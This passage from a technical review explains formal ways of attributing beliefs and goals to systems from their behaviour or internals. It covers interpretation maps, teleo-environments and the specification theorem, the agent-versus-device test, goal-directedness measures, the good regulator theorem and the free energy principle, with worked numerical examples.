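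The conditions also apply to internal states that the machine may never revisit. In the sign-reversed problem above, no belief between 0.143 and 0.21 can occur after the first step. A machine that switched actions at 0.15 instead of 0.164 would therefore behave optimally from the second step on. It would still fail condition 2, because its states between 0.15 and 0.164 give the wrong output. An observer could avoid this by leaving those states out of the description, but would have to know which states to leave out.

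The observer must know how the machine responds to every input in every state. This is easy for a thermostat with four states, but a gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, too many to check one by one. Biehl and Virgo also assume that somebody has already decided where the machine ends and its surroundings begin, and that it is a Moore machine. They ignore how the machine came to exist, which other definitions of agency take into account.

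They present the definition as an example of what an answer could look like. They chose its assumptions for the precision they allow, and don't argue that they are realistic or useful for describing living organisms. They expect that other choices would lead to other notions of an agent. They also don't argue that all agents are rational, or that all agents have beliefs and goals.

A further restriction, which better engineering would not remove, is that an agent can act optimally without keeping track of a belief. Hansen represents policies as finite-state controllers, small machines that can carry out a policy without storing a belief. For the sign-reversed problem, two states are enough. The controller takes action 2 until it receives sensor value 2, takes action 1 once, and then returns to action 2. When the starting belief is 0.5, it makes the same choices as an optimal machine that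 stores the belief, and earns the same reward.

Yet this controller cannot be interpreted as solving that problem, because after action 1 it returns to the same internal state whichever sensor value arrives. ψ can assign only one belief to that state, but the correct belief depends on the sensor value. For example, if the belief was 0.12 before action 1, it should be about 0.22 after value 1 and 0.63 after value 2. An observer who judged by behaviour alone would have no reason to treat the two machines differently. *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, from the same research programme, drops the internal state and interprets only what a system does.

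## What can be attributed from behaviour alone?

An observer who cannot see a system's internal states can use only its sensor values and actions. McGregor and colleagues work out what such an observer can attribute to the system, and give the proofs in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

### Behaviour without an inside

A transducer describes a system only by its behaviour. It consists of a probability for each possible next action and a rule that gives the next transducer for each possible combination of action taken and sensor value received. Suppose a robot waits for one step, and from then on pushes if its latest reading is "closed" and drives if it is "open". Its first transducer gives waiting a probability of 1. If the reading is then "closed", the next transducer gives pushing a probability of 1, and if it is "open", the next transducer gives driving a probability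 of 1. Every later reading determines the next transducer in the same way.

This definition refers to itself and has no starting case. Coinduction, a method for reasoning about infinite objects one step at a time, makes it rigorous. One can also write a transducer as a list that gives, for each sequence of sensor values, the probabilities of the possible sequences of actions, where no action may depend on a later sensor value. Moving on by one step then means conditioning on what has just happened:

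P(later actions | later sensor values, after s and a) = P(a, later actions | s, later sensor values) / P(a)

The robot that logs every reading and the robot that keeps only the latest one, which always act alike, have the same transducer.

### A goal that the system cannot check

To attribute beliefs and a goal, the observer supposes a second transducer that takes the system's actions as inputs and returns a sensor value and a signal, which is either ⊤ for success or ⊥ for nothing. McGregor and colleagues call this transducer a teleo-environment, from the Greek *telos*, meaning goal. The system receives the sensor value but never the signal. The system and the teleo-environment produce their outputs at the same time, so an action can affect only later sensor values and signals.

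The attributed goal is always to bring about at least one success at some time. The signal ⊥ therefore doesn't mean failure, only that no success has come at this step, and a second success adds nothing to the first. Write π for the system's behaviour and ε for the teleo-environment. The probability S(π, ε) of at least one success satisfies

S(π, ε) = P(⊤ now) + Σ P(a, s, ⊥) · S(π′, ε′)

The sum runs over all actions and sensor values. π′ is the behaviour after the system has taken a and received s, and ε′ is the teleo-environment after a, s and ⊥. An attribution ε is permissible if no behaviour has a higher probability of success in ε than π does.

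For the robot at the door, ε might describe a door that usually opens when pushed and a success signal that comes when the robot gets through. The observer can build such an ε from a hidden state h, a model κ and a belief about h. The companion paper shows that stepping ε forward then amounts to Bayesian filtering of that belief. But two models with different hidden states count as the same attribution if they predict the same sensor values and successes. As in the earlier work, the attribution does not depend on the true environment.

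An observer attributes an environment and a goal together, and changing one usually means changing the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) calls attributions "very underdetermined" when both the beliefs and the goals are unknown. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that many attributions are permissible.

### Acting as if nothing has been achieved yet

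In this framework, an attributed belief generally doesn't change by ordinary Bayesian filtering on the actions and sensor values, as an example from McGregor and colleagues shows. With probability 0.9, the system succeeds at the first step and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot distinguish X from Y. Only action A would lead to another success in X, and only action B would lead to a success in Y.

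If the right action always works, the chances of at least one success overall are

A: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

B: 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

The 0.9 appears in both lines because nothing the system does now can undo an earlier success. Its choice matters only if it hasn't succeeded, and in that case it is in Y. Taking B is therefore the best behaviour, even though the system is nine times as likely to be in X as in Y.

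Suppose the observer now updates the attributed belief in the ordinary way, which gives X a probability of 0.9. A system that held this belief and wanted a success after this point would take A, which would have a 0.9 chance of producing one. The actual system takes B, so the updated attribution is not permissible. If the observer also conditions on ⊥, as though the system had learned that it had not succeeded, the probability of Y becomes 1 and B is optimal again.

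McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering because the update depends on the attributed goal as well as the data. The equation for S(π, ε) includes this dependence. Its first term is fixed before the next action, and every later action matters only through ε′, which is conditioned on ⊥.

Oddly, an observer who accepts the same model and sees the same sensor values and actions should then think that the system is probably in X, but attribute to it the certainty that it is in Y.

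The general theorem is that if ε is permissible for π, then after any possible history of actions and sensor values, the value-laden update of ε is permissible for the behaviour that remains. To see why, suppose some other behaviour did better from this point on. A system could then follow π at first and switch to the better behaviour after exactly this history. Because the history has a positive probability of occurring without a success, this combined behaviour would beat π from the start, so π would not have been optimal. This is a version of Bellman's principle, which says that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal. The theorem guarantees that one of the permissible attributions at the next step is a correct update of the present one, but there will usually be other permissible attributions that are not.

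An observer who wants to keep ordinary filtering can change the environment instead. The truncated environment Z(ε) behaves like ε until the first success. After that, it returns the same sensor values as ε would but never signals success again. In the example, this replaces X with an environment X₀ in which no action succeeds. Ordinary filtering then gives X₀ a probability of 0.9 and Y a probability of 0.1. A cannot succeed and B succeeds with probability 0.1, so B is optimal without conditioning on ⊥.

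This works in general because successes after the first never counted. Every behaviour has the same probability of success in Z(ε) as in ε, so Z(ε) is permissible whenever ε is. And in a truncated environment, the ordinary update and the value-laden one rank behaviours in the same order:

S(π, ordinary update) = P(⊥ | s) · S(π, value-laden update)

The factor P(⊥ | s) is the same for every π, so the observer may say either that the system is certain it is in Y, or that it thinks it is probably in X₀, where there is nothing left to gain. The observer could not use any behaviour to choose between these descriptions, although they attribute very different beliefs to the system about where it is.

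### The specification theorem

Some attributions are permissible for every system, because an environment that never signals success makes every behaviour optimal, just as a constant reward does. A stricter demand is that the attribution single out the behaviour. A teleo-environment specifies a behaviour π if π is the only optimal behaviour in it, so that anyone who knew the attributed beliefs and goal could work out what the system would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that π is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment specifies it.

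A behaviour that involves chance cannot be the only optimal one. Suppose that at some point a robot pushes with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7. Its behaviour is a mixture of two others that differ only at that point, where one always pushes and the other always waits. If these succeed with probabilities x and y, the mixture succeeds with probability 0.3x + 0.7y. That average cannot be higher than both x and y, so one of the two does at least as well as the mixture.

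The other half of the theorem uses a testing environment that can be built for any deterministic behaviour π. As long as the system does what π would do, the environment returns a random sensor value at each step and signals success with probability 3/4. After any other action, it never signals success again.

A system that follows π goes n steps without a success with probability (1/4)ⁿ, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other behaviour has some chance of departing from π before its first success, after which it can no longer succeed. Suppose there are two sensor values, "open" and "closed", and a second robot differs from π only in its third action, and only after two "closed" readings. Two such readings have a probability of 1/4, and three steps without success have a probability of 1/64. The third step counts because a success may still arrive at the same moment as the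 wrong action. The second robot therefore fails with probability 1/256, so π is strictly better.

Any success rate strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. The companion paper shows that an environment that specifies a behaviour can never let the system be sure it has succeeded, because the system could then do anything without affecting its success. Every sensor value must also remain possible at every step, because otherwise the environment would not specify what the system does after an impossible one.

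The proof works by attributing to the system the belief that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever help to explain a real system. A deterministic behaviour may also have a much more natural specification, but the theorem guarantees only the contrived one. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". According to the theorem, specifiable behaviours differ from others only in being deterministic, so an observer cannot test for goals by looking for some more distinctive kind of behaviour.

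Decision theorists have similar, older results called representation theorems. According to these, if a person's preferences have certain formal properties, the person ranks options as if by expected value. One such property is that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The options are lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, acts in Savage's and propositions in Bolker's.

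The specification theorem is weaker than the classical representation theorems. Those theorems start from a list of preferences, which an observer of behaviour doesn't have and the specification theorem doesn't supply. Classical representations are also unique apart from fairly simple changes, such as measuring utility from a different zero point, whereas teleo-environments that specify the same behaviour can have little in common. The specification theorem also excludes less, because every deterministic behaviour has a specification, while circular preferences have no expected-utility representation.

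### A driver without memory

The results above come from comparing a system with every possible behaviour, including those that need unlimited memory. To describe a limited system, McGregor and colleagues compare it only with a chosen class of behaviours, such as those a machine with a given amount of memory could produce. An attribution is then permissible if no other behaviour in the class does better.

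Under this change, both theorems can fail. The companion paper shows this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a well-known puzzle in decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to take the second one. The driver has no memory at all, and so cannot know how many exits have gone by. All that such a driver can do is to continue with some fixed probability p at every exit and turn off with probability 1 − p. The driver succeeds by continuing once and then turning off, so

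S = p · (1 − p)

The probability of success is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. A driver who always continues or always turns off never succeeds. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal behaviour for a driver without memory, so this environment specifies a behaviour that involves chance.

If the driver has continued past the first exit, value-laden filtering changes the attributed environment to one where success requires turning off at the next exit. The driver still tosses a coin, so the chance of success is 1/2. Another driver without memory, who turned off with probability 0.99, would have a 0.99 chance. The updated attribution is therefore not permissible, although the original one was.

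The earlier proof requires a system to switch to a better behaviour after a particular history. A driver without memory cannot do this, so the proof does not apply to it. Value-laden filtering does hold for any class in which these switches are always possible, such as the class of all deterministic behaviours.

Adding more memory doesn't remove the difficulty as long as the amount is fixed. The companion paper describes a machine with n memory states that must make a special opening move and from then on repeat the latest of n possible sensor values. Repeating perfectly takes all n states, so a machine that reserves one for the opening move has to handle some sensor value badly. Once the opening is over, another machine with the same amount of memory could do better.

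For a system like the driver, an observer can attribute beliefs and a goal at the start but cannot use the update rule to derive later attributions from them. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on memory and computation may also explain why some attributions are more natural than others, but they have only begun to study this.

### Agents and devices

The specification theorem directly challenges a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues for calculating the probability that a system is an agent, given a record of its inputs and outputs. They describe a "device" directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to optimise.

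They start with even odds. Let D be the average probability of the recorded actions over all the devices under consideration, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let G be the corresponding average over agents with different goals. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | record) = G / (G + D)

They tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device sets the triangle's next move based on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 such combinations, so there are about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but makes errors at an unknown rate. The agent knows the map and its own position, so there is no hidden state, and they infer goals but no beliefs.

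The table gives the negative logarithms of D and G, so lower numbers mean a better explanation, and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
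| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

Most of these verdicts match what a person would say. The odds are about 940 to one that the triangle going straight to a balloon is an agent. The triangle that takes a long detour still counts as an agent, because its balloon is hard to reach by simple reactions.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on which explanations are available. The figure of 30.3 is for agents that may change their goal along the way. For agents with a single fixed goal it is 92.1, and the same record then looks like the work of a device. The random walker is rated a device with probability 0.92, but both explanations fit it poorly. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would score 138.6, better than either. The calculation has no third category, so the 0.92 only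 compares two poor explanations.

### Can simplicity rescue the test?

The circling triangle counts as a device because none of the four permitted goals explains its path. If the observer added the goal of running in circles, they could also explain the path as an agent's. According to the specification theorem, an observer who allows all goals and environments can find an agent explanation for every deterministic behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* concludes that this calls into question whether one can distinguish agents from non-agents in this way, even in principle.

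Orseau and colleagues could reply that their general method doesn't treat all goals as equally plausible. They suggest giving each device and each goal a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the length in bits of its shortest description in some programming language. The goal "do exactly what this device does" then gets a low weight, because its description has to contain the whole device. Winning at go remains a good goal to attribute to AlphaGo, because it can be described without describing AlphaGo.

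This reply has its own difficulty. Describing a device as an agent with a copycat goal takes only a few more bits than describing the device. Orseau and colleagues point out that an agent can also be described as a device while adding little length. The device is a program that contains a planner and the goal, so its description is longer than the goal's by the length of the planner. Leaving random errors aside, neither explanation of a deterministic behaviour can therefore outweigh the other by more than a fixed factor, however long the record. The size of that factor depends on the programming language.

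Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. A device that plans internally is then penalised for the time it spends planning. But the calculation doesn't count the time needed to work out an agent's best actions, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of a goal, so that a goal of length l has weight 2⁻²ˡ instead of 2⁻ˡ.

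We cannot tell from a system's behaviour alone whether the penalty should be doubled or tripled. Favouring simple goals does keep the test from treating every contrived goal as a serious rival. The test compares two ways of describing a system, and the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and language. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling their definition of agency "relative" and the probability subjective.

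### Attempts to measure goal-directedness

Interest in such measures has grown with concern about AI systems that pursue their own goals. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure a system's goals and beliefs, or to show that it lacks them.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do without devices and ask how much better than chance a goal predicts what a system does. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the system, and compare its predictions with uniform guessing:

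score = average log-probability of the system's actions − average log-probability under uniform guessing

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and walks towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing uniformly between the two directions gives −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that ignores the cheese scores 0, and one that always walks towards it scores 0.69. A mouse that always walks away also scores 0.69, because wanting to avoid the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well.

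The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a grid world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area and scored the best behaviour for each size. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better.

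The specification theorem has a counterpart here. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic behaviour has the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions, so they see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. They let the observer restrict what the goals may be about, for instance to the mouse's position and not its movements, and also mention penalising complicated goals. But if the observer leaves out something the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. The method also requires running different behaviours in the environment, so it assumes the environment is known, and it does not attribute beliefs.

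Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to extend the approach of Orseau and colleagues beyond small grid worlds. They compare two ways of generating a random policy, which are to draw a reward function and find a near-optimal policy for it, or to draw the policy directly. A policy's score is how many times more likely it is to have come from a reward function than to have been drawn directly. To keep contrived goals from counting, they use sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few places, as a substitute for simple ones. They estimate the score by training a classifier on policies of both kinds. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

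The results are inconclusive. In Taxi, a standard test in which a program collects and delivers a passenger, the classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that it got stuck in loops, the classifiers' ratings stayed about the same. They took this as evidence that the classifiers had learned something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is.

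They also trained versions of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either every token of each text or one random token from it. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the versions apart, even on a different set of mathematics problems. This test doesn't rely on behaviour alone, and it measures goal-directedness only if training on fewer tokens makes a model more goal-directed, which is an assumption of the experiment.

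Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise both of these measures and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it walks, so wandering at random gets it there as well as any other behaviour. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If the outcome is the same whatever the mouse does, every behaviour scores 0 for that goal, which seems right.

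Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that walks to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. All of these goals would lead it along the same path, and they would lead to different behaviour only in situations the observer hasn't tested. McGregor and colleagues' observer, who knows how the system would respond to every possible input, could rule some of these goals out, but the specification theorem holds even for that observer. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret a score as measuring only how well a formal model fits the system.

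*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) likewise holds that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference that someone has to choose. One could follow Dennett and choose the frame that predicts or explains the most, but the paper does not settle which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

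## Must a system that controls its surroundings have beliefs about them?

A thermostat works if it keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, regardless of what an observer thinks it believes. If any system that did this had to have beliefs about the room, an observer could infer those beliefs from its success alone. Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, have made a similar claim since 1970.

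### What Conant and Ashby proved

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to show that a regulator needs a model. If they succeeded, engineers would know that modelling was not a waste of time, and neurologists would know that a brain must model its surroundings to keep the organism alive.

Let h be the state of the surroundings, which the regulator in this case can see, and let a be its action. Together they determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcome:

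H(z) = −Σ P(z) · log P(z)

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and the best regulator is the one that makes it lowest.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot with equal probability, and a thermostat that senses the weather can heat the room, cool it or do nothing. If it heats in cold weather, cools in hot weather and otherwise does nothing, the room is always comfortable and the entropy of the room's state is zero. If it instead tosses a coin in cold weather to decide whether to heat, the room is comfortable with probability 5/6 and chilly with probability 1/6, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. Shifting probability towards the more likely of two outcomes always lowers the entropy, so the best regulator never leaves a choice between different outcomes to chance.

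An optimal regulator may choose at random between actions with the same outcome, such as running either of two identical fans. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex and exclude it. Their theorem establishes only that, for every remaining regulator, the action is a fixed function of the state, a = f(h). They concede that some optimal regulators are not models, despite their paper's title, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System".

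The function f may also be constant. If a room is so well insulated that the weather doesn't affect its temperature, the simplest optimal thermostat does nothing in any weather. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes that it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model of the system. It also repeats an example of a useless thermostat that achieves low entropy by reliably holding a room at 350 degrees Fahrenheit.

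According to *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Conant and Ashby show only that the best simple regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts based on it. A regulator can be equivalent in this sense without working out the state itself. The post gives a modified theorem with a condition under which the regulator must build an internal model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that Conant and Ashby's theorem also assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state, which leaves no uncertainty for a belief to represent.

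Recent papers still cite the 1970 title as an established result. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) relies on it to claim that a decision-maker needs a good model of whatever it manipulates. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that regulation requires an internal model and that a thermostat has one, and argues only that having one does not make anything conscious.

### Regulation without full knowledge

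In the good-regulator paper of 2025, Virgo and colleagues change both the definition of regulation and the notion of a model. Their agent is a deterministic Moore machine that takes the action α(m) in state m and moves to u(m, s) when it receives the sensor value s. The environment has a hidden state h and a function e that gives the next hidden state and the sensor value. One step of the coupled system is

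(h′, s) = e(h, α(m))

m′ = u(m, s)

The agent receives s but never h. The observer chooses a good set G, which contains the pairs (m, h) that count as success. For the thermostat, G contains every pair in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. For an animal that regulates its own temperature, G restricts the animal's state m and allows any surroundings.

A set of pairs is forward-closed if the coupled system never leaves it once inside. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R that is forward-closed, contains at least one pair and lies within G. A system that starts in R stays in G forever. This requirement is weak, because an agent can meet it even if it fails from every starting point but one.

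### Beliefs as sets of possible states

The interpretation map ψ assigns to each internal state m a set ψ(m) of hidden states that the agent considers possible, without giving them probabilities. The agent is certain if the set has one member, and rules nothing out if the set contains every hidden state. The set can also be empty, which makes the belief absurd because no hidden state would satisfy it.

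The attributed model κ now gives exactly one next hidden state and one sensor value for each h and a. Someone who holds the states in B possible, takes action a and receives s can conclude that the new hidden state is in

update(B, a, s) = { h′ : κ(h, a) = (h′, s) for some h in B }

Suppose a robot believes the door could be open or shut, and in the model we attribute to it, a push always opens the door. After a push, the robot's updated belief is that the door is open.

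Virgo and colleagues also let the agent forget. They call ψ a consistent belief map if, for every m and s,

update(ψ(m), α(m), s) ⊆ ψ(u(m, s))

The new belief must include every state that the update leaves possible, and it may include more. After pushing, the robot may again consider both "open" and "shut" possible, but it must not rule out "open". Exact probabilistic filtering doesn't allow beliefs to be vaguer than the evidence supports.

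A normative map φ describes the agent's goal. The set φ(m) contains the hidden states that would count as success when the agent is in state m. From the attributed point of view, the agent regulates successfully if ψ(m) ⊆ φ(m) for every m and at least one ψ(m) is not empty. The agent then always believes that its goal is satisfied.

### Why regulation and belief coincide

The theorem states that these two descriptions of regulation are equivalent when κ is the environment e. Given R and G, define

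ψ(m) = { h : (m, h) is in R }

φ(m) = { h : (m, h) is in G }

The belief ψ(m) in state m is the set of hidden states that R pairs with m. R is forward-closed if, for each pair (m, h) in R, the next pair (u(m, s), h′) is also in R. In terms of ψ, this means that whenever h is in ψ(m), h′ is in ψ(u(m, s)). For a fixed s, update(ψ(m), α(m), s) is the set of all h′ that follow from the states h in ψ(m) that produce s. If R is forward-closed, this set lies in ψ(u(m, s)), which is the condition for ψ to be a consistent belief map. Each step also works in reverse, so R is forward-closed exactly when ψ is consistent.

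The other two requirements also match. R is a subset of G exactly when each ψ(m) is a subset of φ(m), and R is nonempty exactly when some ψ(m) is nonempty.

The theorem also implies that a system that regulates only itself has beliefs about its surroundings, because ψ(m) always contains states of the environment. For example, an animal that keeps its body temperature steady has beliefs about the weather in this sense.

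### A controller that flips in step

In a small example, the hidden state is 0 or 1, and the action is also 0 or 1. If the action matches the hidden state, the hidden state flips. If it doesn't match, the system fails for good. The only sensor value is a tick that carries no information. The controller has one bit of memory, outputs that bit as its action, and flips the bit at every tick. The coupled system behaves as follows:

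| Memory | Hidden state | Next memory | Next hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | failed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | failed |

The good set contains every pair in which the system has not failed. The only regulating set inside it is {(0, 0), (1, 1)}, so ψ(0) = {0} and ψ(1) = {1}, and the observer reads the controller as always certain of the state that matches its memory. When the controller is certain of 0 and takes action 0, the update gives {1}, which is the belief assigned to its next memory state.

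The observer cannot instead say that the controller knows only that the system hasn't failed. That would assign the belief {0, 1} to both memory states. Taking action 0 with that belief leaves {1, failed} possible, so the next belief, {0, 1}, would rule out failure without any reason. The observer could consistently say that the controller considers all three hidden states possible. But an agent with that belief could not be sure of succeeding, so the belief would not explain the controller's success.

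In this environment, we must attribute beliefs like these to any successful controller, however it works inside. If the controller is in state m and the hidden state differs from α(m), it fails at the next step, so R cannot include that pair. Each ψ(m) is therefore either empty or contains only the hidden state that matches the action α(m).

These beliefs can still be false. If the memory starts at 0 while the hidden state is 1, the same interpretation implies that the controller is certain the state is 0. After the system fails, the controller keeps alternating between two beliefs, each held with certainty, and its sensor does not detect the failure.

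### The doorstop

Virgo and colleagues contrast such systems with a doorstop, which has one internal state, one action and one sensor value. The doorstop regulates the door by being there, so the theorem lets us attribute a belief to it. That belief can never change, because the doorstop has only one internal state.

Suppose the stop lets a door swing from 70 degrees to 80, then from 80 to 90, and holds it at 90. All three positions count as open. The observer may choose {70, 80, 90} as the regulating set, and the doorstop then believes that the door is at one of these angles. An ideal reasoner with the same belief would narrow it to {80, 90} after one step and to {90} after two. The doorstop cannot record this, but it may keep its original belief because the rule permits forgetting.

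The sets {80, 90} and {90} are also forward-closed, and each gives the doorstop a different belief. The attributed belief therefore depends on the observer's choice of R, even with the environment and goal fixed.

At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who searches for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect remains. The detective's beliefs and behaviour both depend on what happens.

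### Do trivial models empty the theorem?

Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, have designed many systems that do their tasks apparently without a model. Among the best known are Valentino Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles, which steer towards or away from a light because each light sensor directly drives a wheel. These vehicles are counterexamples to the claim that every good regulator must contain a model, if "model" means a small copy of the regulator's surroundings. Under the 2025 theorem they have models, but these may be as trivial as the doorstop's.

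A memoryless vehicle usually falls between a doorstop, whose beliefs never change, and a detective, who accumulates evidence. We can describe the vehicle as a Moore machine whose internal state is its latest sensor reading. Its belief may change from "the light is somewhere on the left" to "the light is somewhere on the right", but it cannot combine successive readings. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats models as a continuum, at one end of which the model is implicit in an organism's body and behaviour.

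One could object that the theorem now has no content. It is an equivalence, so saying that a regulator has beliefs in this sense excludes nothing that the definition of regulation had not already excluded. This objection seems right, though limited. Virgo and colleagues themselves reject the practical advice that Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model. For example, a designer can make a doorstop without first modelling the door.

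But the definitions do limit when a model can be trivial. Suppose the goal concerns only the surroundings, the observer takes κ to be the real environment, and every internal state with a non-empty belief has the same belief B. Let a be the action of any one of those states. Because R is forward-closed, a takes every hidden state in B to a hidden state in B. A device that only repeated a would then succeed from any state in B. So the belief can stay constant only if repeating a single action would also work. In the flipping example, neither action works for more than one step, so no successful controller there can have a constant belief about the real environment.

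An observer can still avoid this limit by attributing a model with a single hidden state. Under the theorem, the attributed model can be the real environment but doesn't have to be. Virgo and colleagues note that a simpler model may make more practical sense. They suggest that an agent's model is less trivial the more the agent is "intertwined" with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

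### The internal model principle

According to the internal model principle in control engineering, which Francis and Wonham introduced in 1976, a controller that counteracts a class of disturbances must, under certain conditions, contain a model of whatever produces them. For example, a device that perfectly cancels a steady hum has to generate the same tone itself.

Baltieri and colleagues connect this principle to interpretation maps. In their version, an environment disturbs a plant, the thing to be controlled, and a controller observes the plant's complete state. The whole system must eventually reach its target states from every starting point and stay there. Once the system is there, the controller must run as if it had no inputs.

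Under these assumptions, the controller is a simplified copy of the whole system, which includes the controller. To show that the controller models only the environment, engineers also assume that each environment state corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify.

Reversing such a copy gives the controller's beliefs. Suppose a disturbance cycles through the states 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the controller alternates between two states, one for even numbers and one for odd. Its belief is {0, 2} in the even state and {1, 3} in the odd state. Each belief is the correct update of the other, so the controller has a consistent interpretation.

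Beliefs of this kind change over time, but observations never affect them. They also never overlap. A robot that first considers both "open" and "shut" possible, then looks and considers only "open" possible, has overlapping beliefs because both include "open". The principle therefore covers controllers that change in step with their surroundings but not agents that learn about them.

The 2025 theorem drops the extra assumptions, so the agent may see its surroundings only partly and may react to its sensor all the time. A thermostat in a draughty room has to keep reacting even while the temperature is within range, so it fails the requirement to run without inputs. The flipping controller meets that requirement but never recovers from a bad start. The principle as Baltieri and colleagues state it therefore covers neither controller. Their result still shows that a controller that is a model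 in the engineers' sense also has beliefs in the observer's sense.

### The free energy principle

A rival account is the free energy principle, which began about twenty years ago in the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, presents it as the principle that systems which keep their structure and function over time can, under suitable assumptions, be described as if they minimised a quantity called variational free energy. For an approximate belief q about the hidden state, this quantity is

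F = D(q ‖ P(h | s)) − log P(s)

The first term measures how far q is from the exact Bayesian belief. The second is larger when the sensor value is less probable under the model. The door camera's first "closed" reading has probability 0.6. With natural logarithms, F is 0.570 if the belief that the door is closed stays at 1/2, and 0.511 if it moves to the correct value of 2/3.

Both accounts assign beliefs to internal states, but the model comes from a different source in each. As Virgo and colleagues explained in 2021, the free energy account assumes that the agent and its environment together have a stationary distribution, a pattern of long-run frequencies that does not change. Both the model and the interpretation are derived from that distribution, the interpretation through a "synchronisation map" from internal states to external ones.

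Suppose that in the long run, when the thermometer reads s, the system's internal state averages 2s and the room temperature averages s + 1. An internal state of 40 then corresponds to a reading of 20, and therefore to a room temperature of 21. The system's belief is a normal distribution centred on 21 degrees. This inference works only if different readings have different average internal states.

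An observer who derives the model from the real dynamics has less to choose. Virgo and colleagues suggest that an important idea behind the principle may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment. The account also covers approximate inference and continuous time, which Virgo and colleagues' equations do not. De Vries sees a practical advantage in using a single quantity to guide perception, learning, planning and control in a robot, but argues for this only theoretically and gives no benchmark comparisons.

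Virgo and colleagues prefer to keep a system's model separate from how the system and its surroundings actually behave, so that the model can be wrong, as it is for the robot whose arm has lost its motor. If an observer derived that robot's model from the long-run behaviour of the robot and the door, pushing would have no effect in the model either, and the robot would no longer count as mistaken. Their approach also doesn't require a stationary distribution, which a robot that is learning or wearing out may not have.

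The 2025 theorem uses the real environment as the attributed model, so in that respect it is closer to the free energy principle than the earlier work on interpretation maps was. The regulating set plays much the same role as the principle's stationary distribution, and the theorem grew partly out of an attempt to understand Friston's argument without its approximations. But an observer may choose a different model, and the environment in the theorem may even be one that the observer only imagines. Virgo and colleagues say they do not know whether the two theories are related in a mathematically precise way.

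### Extensions to chance

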